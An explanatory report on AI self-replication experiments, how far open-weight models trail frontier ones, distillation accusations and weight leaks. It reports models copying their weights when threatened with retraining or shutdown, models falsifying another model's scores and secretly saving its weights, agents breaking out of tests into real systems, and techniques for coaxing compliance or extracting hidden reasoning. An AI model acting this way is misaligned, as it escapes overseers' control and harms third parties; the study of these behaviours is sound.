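Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs, more than a model with over four times as many parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 13% of runs, while its predecessor of the same size never succeeded. Air and colleagues say the 27-billion-parameter model is within reach of consumer hardware. However, it would have to be quantized to fit on a gaming card, and they measured its 33% success rate on an A100, a data-center GPU.

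The security research group cleverhans describes an experimental worm whose model needs a single graphics processor. Infected machines without one send their prompts to infected machines that have one. This lets the worm use many more computers, but a machine without a graphics processor can't use the model if it loses contact with those that have one.

### Television boxes instead of data centres

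In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether a model could spread across even weaker hardware, such as smart ovens, unbranded Android television boxes and other cheap connected devices. Criminals already control such devices in large numbers, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls this threat less novel than it seems. However, ordinary malware relies on attacks that somebody prepared for particular devices, while a model might work out how to use an unfamiliar device.

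In one test, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The model it installed was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports in *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* that Qwen's success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. Successive copies can therefore become better at spreading without any change to their weights.

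Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to copy a model to other machines, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole process. Wallstreetcn reports that in four of five runs it installed an 8-billion-parameter model on all eight machines in an isolated network, and in the fifth run it installed the model on seven. But the machines were imitations of Android devices, and the researchers had left them open to anyone on the network. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not publicly demonstrated a model spreading between real consumer devices.

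GLM-5.2 did the difficult work and installed an 8-billion-parameter model small enough to run on weak machines. These copies probably couldn't have continued on their own, given the mistakes that even 30-billion-parameter models made. An independent worm for such devices needs a single model that is small enough to run on them and capable enough to spread. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight ones.

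A model running on television boxes would be extremely slow. Zhou and Freeman themselves set up a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters across 15 boxes that cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Centrum.cz puts the time needed to prepare a new device at 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. Criminals recently controlled about two million boxes in a network called Kimwolf. That many boxes could run some 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100s.

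### Would a model spread a smaller version of itself?

Air and colleagues suggest that a capable model might avoid needing expensive hardware by distilling itself or spreading a different model, but they did not test whether a model would choose to do either. They chose which weights the Claude and GPT models would install, and Zhou and Freeman had GLM-5.2 spread a small model.

An AI agent can spread a different model much more easily than it can make a smaller version of itself. Distillation and careful quantization both take many hours on good processors, while getting an open-weight model takes one download. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, without being told to, instead of copying them from the first machine.

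If a model acting to preserve its goals could access its own weights, it would have reason to quantize those rather than copy a different model, but a person who only wants an effective worm has no reason to care which model it carries.

### When models try

Air and colleagues report that the UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though models have become more capable. Models have attempted it in other experiments, usually after something in the situation gave them a reason to.

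The threat of replacement or retraining can trigger self-copying. Air and colleagues cite work by Meinke and colleagues in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that a new model would replace them. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and in some cases it copied itself without being told to.

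Ordinary work can also lead a model to make copies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models tasks on a cluster of machines where they could start more copies of themselves. They scored each model's risk by how often it made too many copies and how many it made. More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under operational pressure, such as a threat of termination. Because the models already had permission to use the cluster, this behaviour is closer to a badly supervised administrator wasting resources than to an escape. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version of the test, in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of the service that the agent has to keep running.

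Models have also copied other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which a model learned about its relationship with another model from documents. Some models falsified the other model's test scores to protect it, or secretly saved its weights to a different server. Song said the prompt did not mention protecting the other model.

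Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from the design of the experiment. Fortune describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier findings about models resisting shutdown largely to emphatic wording in the prompts. Such wording does not explain Song's results as easily, but the research means that a high rate of self-copying in one artificial situation is weak evidence of how often a model would try it in normal use. Air and colleagues think the tendency could grow as developers train models to pursue long tasks, since an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish its work.

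When a person orders a model to spread, the relevant propensity is how readily it obeys. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 62% of Air and colleagues' requests in the first stage, none in the second and 78% in the third. It often objected to unauthorized access, but presenting the task as a security contest or a safety test could get it to comply.

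## Measurements of how far small and open models trail the strongest ones

The models that copied themselves in these experiments were all open-weight, and open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. Researchers usually express this difference as a lag, the number of months between a model's release and the release of the first frontier model to score as high on the same test. For example, in Epoch AI's data, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when the previous best was 62%, so the lag was about seven months.

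### Models that run on one gaming card

Comparing a single pair of models can be misleading, because one of them may be unusually good, so Epoch AI compared trends in an August 2025 study. It plotted the best scores of frontier models against their release dates, did the same for open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card, and fitted a straight line to each set. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

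| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | many tests combined, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI concluded that anyone with a top gaming graphics card, which cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was longest on LM Arena, but these smaller models were catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

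The study set the size limit at 40 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 5090 and 28 billion for its predecessor, the RTX 4090. The 5090 has 29.8 GiB of memory. Epoch AI set aside 2 GiB for the software and 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, which leaves about 21 GiB for the weights. That is enough for roughly 40 billion weights at 4 bits each, plus scaling factors. Reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens, which would take 15 GiB and lower the limit to about 25 billion. But newer designs need much less memory for text. Brieger's 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B handled 160,000 tokens on the same card.

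Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, contains no 2026 edition of this study. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough comparison, though the group has not made this one itself. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's record of the frontier, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just below that in March 2025 and o3 passed it in April. The lag is therefore a little over ten months. This figure is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the Qwen score runs from below the score of o1 (December 2024) to above that of GPT-5 (August 2025). A 4-bit copy on a gaming card might also do worse than the version Alibaba hosts.

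Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, seems closer to the frontier. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it scored within a point of GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker based on the same index, shows that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. That puts Qwen3.8-27B at least five months behind. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the Artificial Analysis index gave the shortest lag in 2025.

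A small model can match an older frontier model overall and still do worse on factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its medium and low settings. On tasks that require acting over many steps, Qwen scored 55 and GPT-5 (medium) scored 46. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes made-up answers, the two small models scored −42 and −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. This is consistent with Li's results on obscure facts.

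A model that fits on the card can still be too slow to be useful. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested very long texts in a popular program for running models at home, and the first token took about 30 minutes to appear. The testers blamed the program rather than the card, and switched to software built for data centres.

### Open-weight models of any size

Companies, governments and well-funded criminals can run models too large for a single gaming card. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by an average of four months. For each day of that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This method could count an open-weight model as having caught up when it was still slightly behind.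 When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. That is closer to the stricter figure. In October 2025, Epoch AI had used the same index to estimate a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The most recent figures are from 3 December 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

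### Attacks on computer systems

General scores may hide differences in the skills that worry governments most. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

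AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In the second, models had to attack a simulated network from start to finish. One of these networks has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders.

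At advertised prices, a long attack run cost about $85 with either Claude model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a request but complied after they repeated it a few times.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also doesn't assume that open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in cyber capability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Later evaluations suggest this caution was justified. The Decoder reports that when the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the strongest models on its cyber index.

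### The densing law

A lag compares models by date. The "densing law", which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), describes how many parameters a given level of capability requires. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N_ref / N

where N is the model's number of parameters and N_ref is the number that a model from a reference series would need to perform equally well. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. According to the law, the highest density of any model grows exponentially with time t:

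ln ρ_max = A · t + B

Density then doubles every ln 2 / A. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts that researchers fitted A and B to 29 open-weight base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a capability that needs 100 billion parameters today would need about 8 billion in a year.

The formula fits some recent models badly. GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, a difference that should take about 16 months to make up, but the smaller model came within a point of it on the index two months later. GLM-5.2 may have been larger than it needed to be, since the formula describes only the densest models of each period. The index may also overstate what the smaller model can do.

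The Tsinghua researchers acknowledge that nobody can measure a model's absolute capability, so they calculate relative densities from benchmark scores. Training a model to do well on those benchmarks therefore raises its density just as a real improvement would.

The law also fails for factual knowledge. Li calculated that if it held, accuracy on his obscure questions would rise by about 1.3 points a month among models of the same size, but the rise he measured was a tenth of that.

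Part of the growth in density comes from longer training. Epoch AI found that the amount of training text per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models are trained on 20 times the amount of text given by a well-known rule for compute-efficient training. Longer training improves a small model without any new method, but it takes more compute, and each further increase in text helps less.

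The trend also cannot continue for long. The Tsinghua researchers expect the law to hold for "a considerable period", but after three more years at the same rate, a model with 14 million parameters would match the abilities of Qwen3.8-27B, and that is a tenth of the size of the smallest model Li tested.

### Are small models tuned to the tests?

Developers can train on problems similar to those in the public tests people use to compare models, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data, and a model's score then rises more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned this way, so their lag in practical use may be somewhat longer than the consumer-hardware study suggests. It gives the same warning about larger open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see.

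GLM-5.2 shows how much the result depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated it too.

| Evaluation of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capabilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
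| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The lag is shortest on an index built largely from well-known public tests, as one would expect if developers tune their models to those tests. Tuning can't fully explain the difference, because the evaluations also measure different abilities. But the lag is longer on other tests too, such as Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, where open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

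Some evidence also suggests that the scores reflect real ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

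Researchers can only compare models they have scores for, and leading developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves. When they do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

A four-month lag means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. At the frontier's current pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 4.7 points. For models that don't reason at length, the pace is 6 points a year, and the same lag would correspond to a gap of 2 points.

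A lag shows how long ago the frontier passed a certain level, but not how far it has moved since. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Nobody could calculate the lag behind Claude Fable 5 until an open-weight model also reached 60. After an unusually large jump in frontier models, like the one AISI observed in April 2026, the published lag can therefore look short for months, which may reassure or worry readers, before anyone knows how long it takes to catch up.

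A model that trails the frontier can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which it measured as more than half a year behind, could turn already public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenth of the compute?

Whether the lag stays this short depends partly on computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho asks whether developers with so much less compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. A technique that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so he looks for advantages that favour developers with less compute.

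Poorer developers could find better methods faster than richer ones, because they have talented researchers and more reason to try risky ideas that save compute. But testing ideas takes compute, and richer developers can pay much higher salaries. Some methods also bring larger gains in larger training runs. Ho therefore thinks richer developers are more likely to innovate faster.

Developers can also copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. However, even a developer that understands a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the strongest models keep improving. Richer developers can also copy from poorer ones, particularly when the poorer ones publish their models.

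Training on a stronger model's answers is the most promising of the three because it favours developers who are behind, but Ho expects only a severalfold saving from it, which is too small to cover a tenfold deficit. Some abilities also require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do for itself, and a frontier developer can withhold its best model. Ho concludes that poorer developers probably can't make up the whole deficit, though he calls his evidence limited and doesn't rule out that they could.

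On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, a tenfold cut in training compute lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. By this rough estimate, a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the training compute would be about eight months behind. Most of the measured lags are shorter, which suggests that imitation, tuning or a smaller difference in training compute closes part of the gap. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers the simpler explanation that a relatively small model did well because its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its work.

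AI systems that do AI research could widen the gap again, because frontier companies have the best ones. Ho thinks this advantage is small now but will probably grow within a few years.

### How much of the shrinkage comes from AI research?

None of these measurements can answer this question. The models behind the densing law date from 2024 or earlier, before AI tools had a clear effect on engineers' productivity, so people were already making models smaller very quickly without much help from AI. If density had grown faster since then, AI-assisted research could be a cause, but so could longer training, more distillation and more tuning to tests.

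Lags are even less informative, because they depend on how fast both frontier developers and developers of small models work. If AI systems made both groups twice as fast, the lag in months would halve even though the gap in points stayed the same. If AI sped up only the frontier developers, the gap in points would grow, and small models would seem to be falling behind even though they were improving as fast as before.

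To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to know which improvements in released models were found by AI systems, or compare similar teams working with and without AI. The experiments with agents come closest, but they show what agents can do with a particular model and budget, not how much agents contributed to Qwen3.8-27B or GLM-5.3.

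## Case reports: models extracted, leaked and released

American developers and officials explain the short lag of Chinese open-weight models by accusing Chinese companies of adversarial distillation. Outsiders can rarely check such accusations, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' logs. Leaks and releases of weights are much easier to verify, since anyone can download the files and run them.

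### The accusations

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other leading companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI also claimed DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

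Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who replace banned accounts and mix the companies' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

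The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger. The report accuses seven Chinese companies and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, people who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may have been testing Claude, although anyone who ran the published weights was testing Kimi itself.

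Some of the alleged methods involve little or no direct contact with the developer. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries between Claude and its users. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to American models, apparently to harvest the conversations.

Anthropic also claims that its models helped with the research. It says that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and study new network designs, and that SenseTime used it to write the distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, a closed model helped outsiders build the systems that learned from it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that MiniMax itself claims its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training.

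The US government made its accusations in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. Anthropic names all of these companies except StepFun in its report, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

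On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a July attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and eventually found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot.

A more recent accusation has less evidence behind it. In October, The Information cited unnamed people who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that none of the three companies had confirmed this and that nobody had published logs or training data to support it.

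### Extracting hidden reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers hide the full text of this reasoning because it is so useful for training other models, but the model needs it to continue a conversation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI therefore gives the customer's program the reasoning in an encrypted block, which the program sends back with each new request. This way, OpenAI doesn't have to store the reasoning.

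The customer can't read the block, but the service can decrypt it for the model. According to OpenAI, the people behind the July campaign copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out the block's contents, without having to break the encryption or get into a database. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same method on Claude. Other companies used simpler methods. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

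In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, outside researchers describe giving a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which wrote it out as plain text. They tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and could not repeat the attacks after the companies had acknowledged their report. Their work shows that the method was practical at the time of the alleged campaigns, though it can't show who used it.

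### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic describes its evidence in the most detail. In February it said it had linked accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata. It said these data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases other companies had seen activity by the same people. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check them.

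OpenAI revealed less. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to provide more details, citing security. OpenAI also said it did not know whether all the activity was connected or whether the requests had succeeded.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with public release dates. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so none of them can have contributed to the original versions. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released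 during 2025, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have been used for the originals. But the list is wrong as written, which is a reason to be cautious about details that nobody outside the agencies can check.

A different problem with the list for Moonshot is that it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it.

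According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That was more than a week before the peak OpenAI reported for the July campaign against it, so only the small number of requests from the first half of the month could have contributed to K3. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. That is possible, but Moonshot would have had to work quickly, because Fable 5 came out only in June.

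Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also raise questions. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier accusation, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million more between 6 June and the end of July to reach 151 million, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 0.64 million a day before. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so the increase is possible, but the company may also have found older traffic it had missed. Anthropic says Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February, so exchanges from May to July can only have helped with later models.

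Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence, and they leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers don't show that anyone collected millions of answers through fraudulent accounts.

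Some people also look for signs of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. On this basis, one could conclude that DeepSeek switched from training on outputs from OpenAI's models to training on outputs from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI mentions this evidence but is unsure how much weight to give it. A model can also pick up such habits from the many AI-written pages on the internet, so a similar style does not prove that a company deliberately collected another model's answers.

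Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, so they have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, because large distillation campaigns still require advanced chips. Its figures may still be accurate, but they would be more convincing if outsiders could check them against the logs.

### Replies from China

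None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February responded publicly or to requests for comment at the time, according to TechInformed. In July, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

American and Chinese officials discussed the subject that month in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator did not answer Reuters' questions. Chinese policy documents encourage companies to use distillation, particularly in manufacturing, but do not tell them to distill American models. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers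 have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its answers.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

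### How much would the data help?

Epoch AI compares MiniMax's exchanges with Claude to the data DeepSeek used to train R1's smaller students. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which was enough to bring the largest student close to R1 in mathematics. For MiniMax, Epoch AI assumes at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each, a length suggested by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. That would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much.

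Much depends on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic does not give. The American agencies write of billions of tokens and millions of exchanges, which may point to an average closer to 1,000 tokens. The table applies both lengths to Anthropic's counts:

| Company and period | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, up to February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion |
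| Moonshot, up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax, up to February 2026 | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.4 billion | 4 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 23 billion | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12.1 billion | 121 billion |
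| Z.ai, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |

Even at the shorter length, four of these campaigns collected more text than DeepSeek used for R1's students. But not all of it was suitable for training. Z.ai, for example, sent Claude most of its requests over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. By contrast, the 16,000 requests OpenAI counted on two days in July would have yielded at most 160 million tokens at the longer length if every one had succeeded.

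Some abilities require large-scale reinforcement learning, which more text from a teacher model can't replace, though distillers can use the teacher to reduce part of the work. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and that other companies used Claude to write tasks. The distiller still needs processors to run the student model's own attempts at the tasks.

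Distillation can also target a dangerous skill. According to Anthropic, Z.ai prepared for the release of GLM-5.3 by turning public records of software flaws into hacking exercises and collecting solutions from another American company's best model. Z.ai had first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of that model's stronger safeguards. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, later turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's tests. Nobody has measured how much of this ability came from the distilled solutions.

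Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about biology or hacking. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the result holds up, a developer can't prevent this kind of spread just by refusing dangerous questions, because better general reasoning also makes the student more capable in those fields.

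### The charge against American developers

Critics answer that American developers also trained on other people's work without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. Epoch AI repeats, as hearsay, a suggestion that Anthropic's models may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

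The charge weakens the developers' claim that they were wronged, but it doesn't affect whether distillation spreads capabilities. If American companies do train on DeepSeek's answers, capabilities are moving in both directions.

### Leaked and published weights

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

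Smaller and better versions followed within weeks. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran a 4-bit version on a laptop. The same month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training the 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the training.

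In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of one of the company's customers. The leaked file was a quantized version, which is smaller than the original. The leak is not known to have involved a break-in. Companies accused of distillation allegedly collected models' answers rather than stealing their weights.

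Many more copies come from models that developers publish. Brieger had a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B running on a gaming card a week after the model's release, and that copy would keep working even if Alibaba withdrew the original. Download counts only roughly show how far such a model has spread, because an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times and one person may copy a single download to a hundred machines.

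If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, a capability can spread in several steps. Alibaba would have distilled it from Claude and published it in Qwen's weights, which others then quantized to fit on a gaming graphics card. Anthropic's accusation does not mention Qwen 3.8, but it covers 3.5 to 3.7, which includes the two series (3.5 and 3.6) of the open-weight models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' experiments.

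### Agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. According to Business Today, OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the breach.

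Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic uses internally. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

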